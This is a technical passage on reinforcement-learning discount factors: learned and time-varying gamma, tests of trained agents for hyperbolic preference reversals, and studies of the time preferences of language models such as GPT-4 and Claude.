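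Badia and colleagues expected short horizons and a large exploration bonus to work best early in training, and long horizons and a small bonus later. The bandit therefore uses only the 160 most recent episodes for each copy of the agent that collects experience. Half the time it picks a pair of gamma and bonus size at random, and otherwise it favours pairs that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.

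Unlike meta-gradients, the bandit needs no γ′, because it uses the actual game score. But it gets only one result per episode and can't try a gamma outside its list.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. These include Skiing, which gives its only reward at the end of the run, so an agent needs a long horizon to learn from a gate it missed at the start. Badia and colleagues also changed the network and trained it on longer sequences, so we can't tell from this result how much the choice of gamma contributed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) builds on Agent57.

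### Why a learned gamma can collapse

Researchers have kept looking for ways to adapt the horizon since the rising schedule, meta-gradients and Agent57's bandit. In 2026, Samiei and colleagues' agent learned how much weight to give each of ten horizons, and *AdaGamma* trained a small network to choose a gamma between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state.

The AdaGamma paper, from JD.com and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, found that the obvious way to train this network, adjusting γ(s) to reduce the temporal-difference error, r + γ(s) v(s′) - v(s), fails. Suppose the reward is 1, the next state's stored value is 10 and the current state's stored value is 10.2. A gamma of 0.92 makes the error exactly 0, even if both stored values are wrong. In a simulated robot task, this method gave nearly the same gamma in every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. Testing the error on separate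 data, as Xu and colleagues did, didn't solve the problem, and the average gamma fell to the lower limit of 0.9 in all three tasks.

AdaGamma instead compares r + γ(s) v(s′) with a return measured over several steps and discounted by a separate reference gamma. If that return is 10.5 in the example, the best γ(s) is 0.95, and the network can't change the 10.5 by choosing a different gamma. The reference gamma serves the same purpose as γ′, although in some versions it slowly follows the average of the learned gammas. With this method, the standard deviation of γ(s) across states rose to 0.022.

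The learned γ(s) is a training setting rather than part of the goal. If the stored values were exact under the reference gamma, the best γ(s) would equal the reference in every state, leaving aside SAC's bonus for varied actions. Differences between states therefore reflect errors in the current values, not a preference about when rewards should arrive.

On the simulated Humanoid robot, SAC's reward rose from about 5,371 with a fixed gamma to 6,908 with AdaGamma. Another adaptive method, based on uncertainty, reached 6,606. In the robot task with safety costs, SAC's reward barely changed (27.8 against 28.3). Average costs fell from 52.5 to 29.4 but varied widely. In a four-week trial on JD's logistics platform, AdaGamma also showed a statistically significant improvement over ordinary SAC.

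### An agent whose own gamma changes

In all these methods, gamma is a means to a better final policy. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, studies agents for which gamma is the goal and changes with age. At step t the agent has a discount factor g(t), which it applies to its whole future:

G(t) = r(t) + g(t) r(t+1) + g(t)² r(t+2) + …

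A hyperbolic agent, by contrast, uses the same list of weights at every age, but the ratio between successive weights varies.

In the paper's example, an agent chooses between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. Its gamma falls from 0.95 at step 0 to 0.75 at step 1, but a drop to 0.9 would be enough to make it switch from the later reward to the earlier one.

| Current step | Gamma | 100 at step 3 | 110 at step 4 |
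|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| 1, if gamma stays the same | 0.95 | 90.3 | 94.3 |
| 1, after a small drop | 0.9 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| 1, after the paper's drop | 0.75 | 56.3 | 46.4 |

Measured from step 3, the later reward is worth 110 × 0.95 = 104.5 at the higher gamma and 110 × 0.9 = 99 at the lower one, compared with 100 for the earlier reward. The agent switches to the earlier reward when gamma falls below about 0.909, the same threshold as in the first example with these rewards. This isn't a preference reversal in the strict sense, because the switch doesn't depend on the distance to the rewards.

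The switch in gamma can leave the agent with a lower return, whichever gamma is used to calculate it. Suppose the agent must give up a reward of 2 at step 0 to keep the 110 available. With gamma at 0.95, the 110 is worth 87.6 after subtracting the 2, and the 100 is worth 85.7, so the agent gives up the 2. At step 1 its gamma drops to 0.9 and it chooses the 100, which it could have had without giving up anything.

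### The agent as a game among its selves

An agent that knows how its gamma will change can avoid such waste. The 2023 paper treats each time step as a separate player that chooses one action and values future rewards using that step's gamma, and the solution is an equilibrium policy of this game.

An equilibrium can require an action that isn't best under any of the agent's gammas. In one of the paper's examples, the first player has a gamma of 0.1 and all later players have 0.8. The agent should stay where it is if gamma is always 0.1, and move to a second state if gamma is always 0.8. But the first player knows that if it stays, the next player will leave for the second state and earn nothing on the way. It therefore moves to a third state, which gives a reward of 4 immediately and 3 at every later step.

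Lattimore and Hutter had proved that an equilibrium exists, but their proof doesn't show how to find one. The 2023 paper gives a procedure for cases where gamma converges to a limit. Once gamma is close enough to the limit, all later players have the same best policy. The procedure assigns them that policy, then works backwards to step 0. Each earlier player has to evaluate the later actions with its own gamma, so the computation grows with the square of the number of steps before gamma gets that close.

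This fails if different policies tie for best at gamma's limit. In the earlier task with two loops, the best policy switches at a gamma of 0.5. If gamma approaches 0.5 while alternating between values above and below it, the best policy never stops changing, so the procedure has no settled policy to start from. A finite task has only finitely many values of gamma at which the best policy switches, for the same reason that Blackwell's threshold exists.

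Finding an exact equilibrium can also take a very long time. The paper proves that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. This holds even if gamma has one positive value until step T and is 0 afterwards. The problem is hard because a large T can be written in few digits (a million takes only 20 in binary), and this hardness disappears if the running time may grow with T itself. With a constant gamma, a planner can find the best policy in polynomial time.

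If gamma approaches a limit, there is always an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy. This holds even if policies tie at the limit. The paper's algorithm treats gamma as constant once its remaining changes are small enough. For a task with 10 states, rewards of at most 1, a limit known to be below 0.99 and ε = 1, the remaining changes must be at most 10⁻¹⁰. If gamma starts 0.08 below its limit and the gap halves at every step, gamma gets that close after about 30 steps. If the gap is 0.08/t at step t, it takes about 800 million steps.

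### When a training schedule changes the agent's goal

Changing gamma during training does no harm of this kind if the designer fixes it before deployment, because the finished agent never acts on the earlier gammas. Agent57 also keeps gamma constant during each episode, so a change of gamma can't interrupt a plan.

If gamma changes during a continuing task, however, an agent that keeps learning while deployed starts a plan under one gamma and reconsiders it under another. A schedule that raises gamma from 0.9 to 0.95 makes the agent abandon a plan to take the reward of 100 and wait for the reward of 110 instead. The agent then behaves as if its goal changes with age, though the designer may regard gamma as only a training setting.

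An agent whose gamma changes will usually follow the naive policy, because standard learning algorithms estimate values as if the current gamma will last forever. The agent can't work out an equilibrium unless it knows its future gammas, and if gamma is adjusted by meta-gradients, these depend on experience it hasn't had yet.

*POMRL* (2022) describes a schedule that Dong and colleagues (2021) designed for a never-ending task. The schedule divides the agent's life into longer and longer phases and sets gamma to 1 - 1/T^(1/5) in a phase of length T. Gamma is 0.9 in a phase of 100,000 steps and 0.99 in one of 10 billion. Each new gamma applies to the agent's whole future, so a plan that spans two phases can change at the boundary. Power discounting by age also lengthens the horizon, but without this inconsistency.

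If an agent must keep learning, its designer can freeze gamma and update only the value estimates and the policy. The agent may still change its plans, but only because its estimates have changed. If gamma must change too, the safest time is between episodes, or after the agent has finished any job it has started.

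## Testing reinforcement learning agents for preference reversals

An agent's discount weights show whether it could reverse its preferences, but not whether it does. Training with hyperbolic weights may still produce a committed policy, and an agent with a constant gamma may drop its plans for reasons unrelated to discounting. A tester therefore has to watch the agent choose between the same two rewards at several distances from them.

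### A test procedure

Suppose a corridor leads to a fork, where the agent can take a reward of 100 immediately or wait one step for 110. The tester runs three kinds of episode:

- binding: the agent chooses its reward at the corridor's entrance and can't change it later
- free: the agent walks down the corridor and chooses at the fork
- fresh start: the episode begins at the fork

The table shows what different agents should choose when the corridor is 30 steps long. The hyperbolic agents have k = 1.

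| Agent | Binding | Free | Fresh start | Would pay for a binding choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | no |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 110 | 110 | 110 | no |
| Hyperbolic, naive policy | 110 | 100 | 100 | no |
| Hyperbolic, equilibrium policy | 110 | 100 | 100 | yes, up to 0.21 |
| Hyperbolic, committed policy | 110 | 110 | 100 | no |

A reversal appears as a difference between the binding and free choices. The committed agent also chooses differently in binding choices and fresh starts, but it never switches during an episode, so comparing those two cases isn't enough to identify a reversal. The last column shows whether an agent foresees its own switch.

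The full procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate from the agent's discount weights the distance at which its preference should switch.
2. Train the agent on all three kinds of episode with corridors of many lengths, so that no distance in the test is unfamiliar.
3. Turn off learning and exploration.
4. Offer the same pair of rewards at several distances on both sides of the predicted switch. If the agent makes explicit plans, save the plan at every step and compare it with the action the agent later takes.
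5. Repeat the test on agents trained from different random seeds, and on exponential agents with the same network.

The number of trained agents matters more than the number of episodes run with each one, since a frozen agent that doesn't act at random makes the same choice every time. If none of ten agents reverses its preference, the true share that would could still be as high as 26 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). With 30 agents, the limit falls to about 10 per cent.

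### Choosing rewards that can show a switch

Many pairs of rewards would never produce a reversal. If a reward y arrives D steps after a smaller reward x, a hyperbolic agent is indifferent when the smaller one is

xD/(y - x) - 1/k

steps away. For 100 against 110 one step later, with k = 1, this gives the nine steps found earlier. With k = 0.01, the value that Fedus and colleagues list for their Atari agents, the result is -90, so the agent waits at every distance and the test shows nothing. Making the second reward 20 steps later moves the switch to a distance of 100 steps.

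Even then, those Atari agents shouldn't reverse. Their gammas are capped at 0.99, and this cap multiplies the ratio between the two weights by a further 0.99^20, or about 0.82. The ratio therefore stays below the 0.909 needed to make waiting worthwhile, so the agents should take the 100 at every distance. The tester has to predict their choices from their actual weights, not from the hyperbolic formula those weights approximate.

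Reward clipping can also spoil the test. Many Atari programs cut large rewards down to 1 during training, which makes rewards of 100 and 110 identical to the agent.

### What can look like a reversal

Several other causes can make an agent abandon a plan.

| Cause | How to rule it out |
|---|---|
| The planner searches only a few steps ahead | Double the search depth and see whether the switch moves or disappears |
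| The agent's values are wrong | Compare them with average returns from simulated runs |
| The agent explores at random | Turn exploration off, or compare choice probabilities |
| The agent has learned something about risk or timing | Remove the risk, fix the timing, and compare free choices with fresh starts |
| The agent is still learning, or its gamma is changing | Freeze the network and gamma before the first choice |

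A short search horizon often makes an agent switch from the sooner reward to the later one when the later one comes within the horizon, which is the opposite of the switch that hyperbolic discounting causes. But a short horizon can also cause endless postponement, as when an agent with a two-step horizon always plans to collect at the next step. A tester who only counts mismatches between plans and actions would confuse the effects of a short horizon with hyperbolic discounting.

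Value errors and exploration should produce switches in both directions. If an agent acts at random 10 per cent of the time and has two actions at the fork, it makes the wrong choice in 5 per cent of episodes. Several switches towards the reward of 100 and none towards the reward of 110 are therefore better evidence of a reversal than the total number of switches. Systematic value errors can still favour one direction, so the tester also needs exponential agents for comparison.

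New information is harder to rule out as the cause of a reversal, because an agent may bring habits from training. An agent trained where rewards sometimes arrive early, like Dasgupta and Maskin's blackbird, might treat an uneventful walk as a sign that the later reward will be slow. It could then take the 100 after the walk but wait for the 110 when started fresh at the same point. A naive hyperbolic agent takes the 100 in both cases, because its choice depends only on the distance to the rewards.

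### Endless postponement in AIXIjs

Lamont and colleagues compared an agent's plans with its later actions in AIXIjs, a program that runs universal agents in a web browser. They used AIμ, which already knows its environment. At every time step, the agent could either take a reward of 4 or move towards a reward of 1,000, which it received on the sixth consecutive move. Taking the 4 sent it back to the beginning. Over 200 time steps, an agent that always went for the large reward earned 33,000, while one that always took the small reward earned 792.

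The agent planned with Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The exploration constant controls how often the search tries actions that look worse.

| Discounting | Search depth | Exploration constant | Simulated futures per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (exponential) | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
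| Power by age | 7 | 0.001 | 100,000 |

Power discounting needed a more careful search because its weights become very small as the agent ages, and the exploration term would otherwise outweigh the differences between actions. To save time, Lamont and colleagues reduced the search depth to seven steps, which they describe as the minimum for detecting the large reward.

The test counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier. It ignored older plans because planned steps near the search limit are unreliable. This avoids false positives but can miss reversals that develop over several steps.

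With geometric discounting, the agent always took the reward of 4 when gamma was 0.4 or less and always pursued the reward of 1,000 when gamma was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched between the two, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to search errors. With power discounting and weights of 1/t^1.01, the agent took the 4 for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two rewards, and finally pursued only the 1,000, earning 15,412 in total. Neither form of discounting produced any inconsistent actions.

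Lamont and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting at 11 values of k (written κ in their paper), from 1.0 to 3.0. Only k = 1.8 produced inconsistent actions, one at each of the 200 steps. The agent planned to take the reward of 4 once more, spend the next six steps getting the reward of 1,000, and then take three more 4s. It made this same plan at every step, so it never started on the large reward. The final 4s appeared in the plan only because the search couldn't reach a second reward of 1,000.

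### Checking the result against the formula

This result doesn't follow from the discount function that Lamont and colleagues print, 1/(1 + kt). The calculations below are a separate check that doesn't appear in their paper. In them, the first action's reward has a delay of 0, so the 1,000 has a delay of 5 if the agent starts immediately and 6 if it first takes a 4.

| k | Start now | Take 4, then start |
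|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 166.7 | 146.9 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 88.7 |
| 3.0 | 62.5 | 56.6 |
| 10 | 19.6 | 20.4 |

The agent should therefore start immediately at every value of k in the experiment. Postponement becomes the better plan only when k is above about 8. Above that value, the best ten-step plan is exactly the one recorded for the agent at k = 1.8, however large k becomes, so postponement should occur over a wide range of settings rather than at a single one. Taking the 4 ten times in a row is never the best plan under this formula. If delays are counted from 1 instead of 0, starting immediately is better even at k = 10.

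The direction of the threshold is also wrong in the full paper. It reports short-sighted behaviour for k up to 1.8 and far-sighted behaviour above that, although a larger k means steeper discounting. Lamont and colleagues' extended abstract for the AAMAS conference in effect corrects this by reporting far-sighted behaviour below 1.8. But the abstract keeps the threshold at 1.8, and their poster also reports inconsistency only at that value.

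The other results show a similar discrepancy. With gamma at 0.4, the 1,000 is worth 10.2 and six rewards of 4 are worth 6.6, so the agent should pursue the 1,000. With gamma at 0.5, the 1,000 is worth nearly four times as much as the six rewards (31.3 against 7.9). With the power weights, the 1,000 is worth 164 at the first step and six rewards of 4 are worth about 10, yet the agent took the 4 for about 100 steps.

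In all these cases the simulated agent was less patient than exact planning would make it. The search may have undervalued long sequences of actions, or the code may have discounted more steeply than the printed formulas. Random search errors are unlikely to explain the postponement, since the plan was identical at all 200 steps. Anyone who wants to settle the matter can start from the public code that Aslanides provides in *AIXIjs*. Lamont and colleagues used version 3911d73 for the hyperbolic runs and warn that later versions may need different search settings.

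The experiment is still a useful illustration, because a naive hyperbolic agent would postpone forever at k = 10. A tester could get the same behaviour at k = 1.8 from the printed formula by raising the small reward from 4 to 20. Starting immediately would still be worth 100, but waiting one step would be worth 104.7. The threshold of 1.8 shouldn't be used to predict how other agents will behave. Agents at other settings took no inconsistent actions, but they may still have been inconsistent, since each faced only one pair of rewards.

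### Two goals in wealth management

Moghimi and colleagues report preference reversals in a simulated investment task. An agent starts with wealth of 100 and chooses among 15 portfolios in each period. Halfway through, it can spend 100 on an early goal, and at the end it can spend 150 on a late one. Buying the early goal usually leaves too little for the late one.

When the two goals were equally valuable, agents with different discount functions behaved alike and bought the early goal whenever they could afford it. The table shows risk-neutral agents in a 30-period task where the late goal was worth 2,000 and the early one 1,000. The percentages are averages over three training runs, each tested on 10,000 episodes. The last column follows from the discount functions.

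| Discounting | Reached early goal | Reached late goal | Weight on late goal divided by weight on early goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 73.7% | 1 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 27.5% | 69.8% | 0.86 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 43.8% | 58.7% | 0.70 |

The results show that the hyperbolic agents were less patient over this interval than the exponential ones. In a blog post about the work, Moghimi and colleagues call this a "clear preference reversal", but each row describes separately trained agents, and each agent follows a committed policy that maximizes the return as judged from the first period. The ratio between an agent's weights on the two goals never changes, so its preference between them should not reverse.

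An exponential discount function could give the same best policy as the hyperbolic one. Rewards arrive on only two dates, so a risk-neutral agent's best policy depends on the discount function only through the ratio in the last column. An exponential agent with a gamma of 0.9765 would have the same ratio of 0.70. The difference was smaller in a version with 10 periods, where the hyperbolic agents reached the early goal 28.3 per cent of the time and the exponential agents 25.7 per cent.

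Risk aversion hid the effect of discounting. Moghimi and colleagues also trained agents to maximize their average result in the worst 10 per cent of cases. In the 30-period task with the more valuable late goal, these agents reached the early goal 84.2 per cent of the time with hyperbolic discounting and 88.9 per cent without discounting. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Tests for reversals should therefore use guaranteed rewards, or at least rewards with the same risk.

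Part of the disagreement is about words. Moghimi and colleagues illustrate a reversal with an agent that takes $1 now over $1.10 one step later but prefers the $1.10 when both are a year away. They say that a stationary policy can't capture this, which is true if the agent must act differently in the same state at different times. In the corridor, however, the agent's position determines its distance from the rewards, so a stationary policy can choose the reward of 110 in a binding episode and the reward of 100 at the fork.

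### Helping a person who discounts hyperbolically

Testing for reversals can also matter when the agent is a person whose behavior an AI system has to predict. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) consider an app that encourages someone to do physical therapy in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*. The person can pursue a distant goal or settle for a nearer distraction, such as television. The app can make the person more far-sighted for one step, but it incurs a small penalty for doing so.

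Moore and colleagues ask whether the app can treat a hyperbolic person as an exponential one. They recommend a gamma of 1/(1 + k), the ratio of the person's second discount weight to the first. Later ratios are higher, so the exponential model never gives a delayed reward more weight than the person does. The model therefore predicts the distraction whenever the person would choose it, and the app doesn't miss a necessary intervention. The proof assumes predictable moves, no rewards along the way, and an app that treats its interventions as fully effective. The more common choice, e^(-k), is also safe, but it is lower (0.37 rather than 0.5 when k = 1) and so leads to more unnecessary interventions.

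Moore and colleagues tested the app on simulated people in 1,000 random tasks with 8 to 20 states, running each task five times. When the app had to learn each task's transitions, the exponential model with a gamma of 1/(1 + k) earned more reward than the hyperbolic model, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately but missed more of the interventions they needed. When the hyperbolic model was given the true transitions, it performed as well as an app given full information about the person. Its weakness therefore came from combining hyperbolic values with poorly learned transitions.

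Moore and colleagues didn't include preference reversals, because their simulated people don't replan as they go. This leaves out a case where the hyperbolic model should help. Suppose a person with k = 1 passes a distraction worth 0.4 on the way to a goal worth 1, two steps past it. One step before the distraction, the person values the goal more (0.25 versus 0.2), but on reaching the distraction, they value the distraction more (0.4 versus 0.33).

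| Where the person is | Value of distraction | Value of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the distraction | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| At the distraction | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The person sets out for the goal but gives in to a distraction on the way, so the app has to intervene at the distraction. An exponential model with gamma at 0.5 predicts from the start that the person will choose the distraction, so the app intervenes too early as well as at the right time. With gamma at 0.7, the model predicts that the person will reach the goal unaided, so the app never helps. A hyperbolic model that allows the person to replan would predict the switch from the goal to the distraction. Moore and colleagues suggest that such a model could also support interventions in which the person commits to the goal in advance.

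### What choices reveal about discounting

Unlike the app's designer, who knows what the person is trying to achieve, an observer in inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the agent's rewards from its behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study how much an observer can learn about the rewards if the agent doesn't discount exponentially.

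In one example, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of -1 or go home for 0. If it buys the membership, it can then either go home or exercise for a reward of -16 and receive the benefits, worth 30, one step later. With k = 1, buying and exercising is worth -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from the start. After the purchase, exercising is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, so the agent would rather go home.

| Policy | What the agent does | Value from the start |
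|---|---|---|
| Committed | buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Equilibrium | goes home immediately | 0 |
| Naive | buys the membership and goes home | -1 |

With these rewards, only the naive agent behaves in a way exponential discounting can't explain, because it buys a membership it never uses. An exponential agent with a gamma of 0.9 would buy the membership and exercise, like the committed agent, while one with a gamma of 0.5 would go home immediately, like the equilibrium agent. So an agent that never visibly abandons a plan may still discount hyperbolically.

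The observer may also fail to learn what the agent wants. Suppose the benefits of exercise were worth 10 instead of 30. The equilibrium agent would still go home, but going home would also be the best plan from the start. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with two reward functions that have different best plans. The observer can learn more from noisy choices, because an agent that sometimes makes mistakes makes small ones more often than large ones. Skalse and Abate analyse noisy versions of all three policies and prove that, in general, the observer still can't infer enough about the rewards to identify the best policy.

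Their result is a mathematical limit on what an observer can infer from behaviour, even with unlimited data, so a better learning algorithm can't remove the problem. A test for reversals avoids much of it because the tester sets the rewards. Schultheis and colleagues' method of estimating a discount function from switching times also requires known rewards. If the agent was trained on someone else's reward function, the tester first has to check how much the agent values each reward when both are immediately available.

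### Tests of trained deep agents

Direct tests of deep reinforcement learning agents are very rare. Lamont and colleagues' agent searched a known environment rather than learning. Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested choices at different delays, but their micro-agents used small tables of values, and they didn't compare the agents' plans with later actions. Pathworld has only one decision, so it can't show a preference reversal. Moghimi and colleagues trained neural networks on the wealth task, but they compared different agents, each committed to its policy.

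Atari scores can't show whether an agent's preferences reverse, because they don't show which of two rewards it would choose at different distances. Moghimi and colleagues also compared their consistent hyperbolic agent with an ordinary exponential one on Atari games. The hyperbolic agent scored higher in 40 of 50 games, with a median improvement of 51.3 per cent. But the exponential agent had only one value head and no clock, so discounting may not explain the difference.

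The fixed-weight agent that Moghimi and colleagues used for comparison would suit a direct test. It has k = 0.05 and ten gammas, the largest about 0.999. If those gammas reproduced the hyperbolic curve exactly, the agent would prefer a reward of 100 to a reward of 150 arriving 20 steps later when the 100 was less than 20 steps away, and would prefer the 150 from further back. The tester would have to train the agent without reward clipping and recalculate the point where its preference switches from its actual weights. The test would also have to offer binding choices. If all the agent's heads learn from the same next action, its value estimates already reflect taking the 100 later, so its plan would match its later action even though, from far enough away, it would choose to bind itself to the 150.

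## Testing language models for time preferences

A tester can ask a language model to choose between two sums of money paid on different dates, without building an environment or training an agent in it. The choices are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the model never receives the money and its answer can depend on how the question is worded.

### From choices to a discount curve

Most tests offer the model a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. The tester keeps the sooner sum fixed and varies the later one until the model chooses each about half the time. That later sum is the indifference point for its delay. If the sooner sum is available immediately, dividing it by the indifference point gives the discount weight. The tester repeats this at several delays and checks whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve fits the weights better.

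Suppose a model is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in 30 days, so its weight at 30 days is 100/150, or 0.667. For a hyperbolic curve through this point, 1 + 30k = 1.5, so k is 0.0167 per day. For an exponential curve, γ^30 = 0.667, so γ is 0.9866 per day. Both curves fit this single point exactly, but they predict different answers to other questions.

| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.0167 | Exponential, γ = 0.9866 |
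|---|---|---|
| Sum in 365 days that is worth $100 now | $708 | about $13,900 |
| $100 in 365 days against $150 in 395 days | 14.1 against 19.8 | 0.72 against 0.72 |

Asking about a longer delay shows which curve fits better. Adding the same delay to both offers tests for a reversal. If the later sum is $145 instead of $150, both curves predict that the model will take the $100 now. With 365 days added to both offers, only the hyperbolic curve predicts that the model will switch to the $145.

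A better hyperbolic fit therefore predicts a reversal only if the same curve also describes the model's choices when both sums are far away. Even the test with a common delay records both preferences at the same moment, like most of the human evidence. To test whether the preference changes as the payments get closer, the tester could keep both payment dates fixed and change only the current date given in the prompt, using a new conversation each time.

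### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told the model to assume it was a survey participant who earned a currency called "tokens". The model then chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger sum 1 to 36 months after that, which included yearly interest of 5 to 200 per cent. Goli and Singh asked 63 such questions in each of 22 languages and collected 100 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and 10 from GPT-4.

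GPT-3.5 chose the later sum 22 per cent of the time, and the interest rate made almost no difference. It did respond to amounts when both sums arrived at the same time, so it seems to have compared dates first and amounts only if the dates were equal. None of the kinds of discount function described so far produces that behaviour. GPT-4 chose the later sum only 16 per cent of the time but did respond to the interest rate.

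Goli and Singh estimated GPT-4's yearly discount rate at 119 per cent when they asked in English about US dollars. They compared this with estimates of 4 to 30 per cent for people and concluded that GPT-4 was much less patient. *LLM economicus?* (2024) also found that language models discounted more steeply than people, over delays from one month to 50 years.

More recently, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and fitted hyperbolic curves. The models' k was below 0.005 a day, three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013. But when all the estimates are converted to the same unit, the human figures used in the two studies are very different.

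| Estimate | Value today of $100 in one year |
|---|---|
| People, in the studies that Goli and Singh cite | $77 to $96 |
| GPT-4, in English and dollars | $46 |
| Language models, Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $39 to $63 |
| People, Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $17 |

The conversion extends the fitted curves to a full year, so the figures are rough. Still, the 2023 estimate for GPT-4 is within the range for the models in the 2026 study. Much of the apparent change from impatient to patient models comes from the choice of human comparison.

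None of these three studies compares the curves or shows a reversal. Goli and Singh fitted only an exponential curve, while *LLM economicus?* and Rios-Sialer and colleagues report hyperbolic ones. Goli and Singh kept the sooner sum a month away in every question to avoid present bias, which is the extra attraction of an immediate reward.

### When a hyperbolic curve fits better

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve better describes how language models discount future money. The models chose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The researchers estimated the indifference point at each delay, converted these points into discount weights, and measured the average distance from the weights to the best-fitting curve of each type. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fit closely and the exponential curve fit poorly.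 Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with capability and the exponential fit got worse.

The trend excludes models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. Every question also included an immediate payment, so the test can't separate hyperbolic discounting from present bias. Suppose a model discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.99 a month. It gives a payment a weight of 0.62 at 12 months and 0.38 at 60. A hyperbolic curve that matches the weight at 60 months gives 0.76 at 12 months, which is closer than the 0.83 from an exponential curve, even though the model doesn't discount hyperbolically.

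*Utility Engineering* concludes from the hyperbolic fit that larger models place considerable weight on future value, but the shape of the curve alone doesn't support this. With k = 1 per month, a hyperbolic model gives a payment 60 months away a weight of 0.016, while an exponential model with a monthly γ of 0.99 gives it 0.55. The size of k matters more than the shape of the curve over any delay that the test covered.

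*Artificial Finance* (2025) estimates present bias and patience separately, as the β and γ of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and compares seven models with people in 53 countries. The models mostly ranked among the more patient countries and showed weaker present bias. Four of the models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, had a γ above 1, which makes little economic sense because it implies that a payment is worth more the later it arrives.

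Gemini's median β was 1.13, the reverse of present bias. With that β and a γ of 0.9 per period, a model would wait one period for $105 rather than take $100 immediately, since it would value the delayed $105 at about $107. If both payments were moved further into the future, the model would prefer the $100, since the later $105 would be worth only 94.5% as much. This is the opposite of the switch that hyperbolic discounting predicts. However, these are fitted parameters, and the paper suggests that the odd values reflect incoherent answers.

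### A direct test for reversals

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested the effect of adding the same delay to both options. They gave each model two choices that people have also faced, one between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and the other between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Both questions appeared in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them as completely separate. People tend to take the $100 in the first choice and the $110 in the second. The table shows the results of 100 runs per model.

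| Model | Human pattern | Consistent choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% | 7% |

Three of the four models therefore almost always made the pair of choices that hyperbolic discounting predicts. This is much closer to a preference reversal than a well-fitting curve is, although no model made the first choice and later reversed it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

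The result is hard to reconcile with the shallow discount curves from the questionnaire. A hyperbolic discounter prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow only if k is above 0.1 per day. With k at 0.005, the $110 is worth $109.45 today, so the discounter should wait. The two studies didn't use the same models, but a twentyfold difference in k suggests that something besides hyperbolic discounting is involved. Present bias would explain the choices more easily, since a β below about 0.91 would make the immediate $100 more attractive.

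The models may also have learned the answer from their training data. Bini and colleagues took the question from the review by Frederick and colleagues, and it often appears with the same amounts in writing about hyperbolic discounting. A model trained on such texts could reproduce the well-known answer without comparing the sums. The 100 runs don't rule this out, because they repeat a single prompt and so show only how reliably a model answers it. A convincing test would use many unfamiliar amounts and delays.

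### Language, order and reasoning

GPT-4's patience varied widely between languages in Goli and Singh's test. It chose the later sum 29 per cent of the time in Malay and 4.9 per cent in Russian. Goli and Singh also compared languages that can describe the future in the present tense, such as German, with languages that usually need a future marker, such as English. Some research links the first kind to more patience in people. GPT-4's estimated yearly discount rate was between 172 and 195 per cent for the first kind and between 195 and 221 per cent for the second. This difference is small compared with the gap between Malay and Russian. GPT translated the prompts, so some of the variation may come from the translations.

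GPT-4 chose the later option 34.5 per cent of the time when it reasoned before answering, up from 16 per cent without reasoning. But Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning increased present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters, while it made one with 8 billion more patient. Testers comparing models therefore have to use the same reasoning mode for all of them or report each mode separately.

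The order of the options can make a model look indifferent when it isn't weighing them at all. If the tester shuffles the order, a model that always picks the first option will choose the later sum about half the time, whatever the amounts and delays. The tester can detect this by calculating the results for each order separately.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and told it the date by which the investment had to pay off. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model still picked the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward had almost no effect. When the prompt gave no deadline, the model's preference was stable whichever option came first. Consistent answers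 to one kind of question are therefore weak evidence that a model will handle time sensibly in another.

Of the 30 models tested, only advanced commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose the deliverable option at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models reached that rate with a simple either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines. The test measures whether a model can respect a deadline rather than how patient it is, but a model that fails can't give meaningful answers about patience when deadlines matter.

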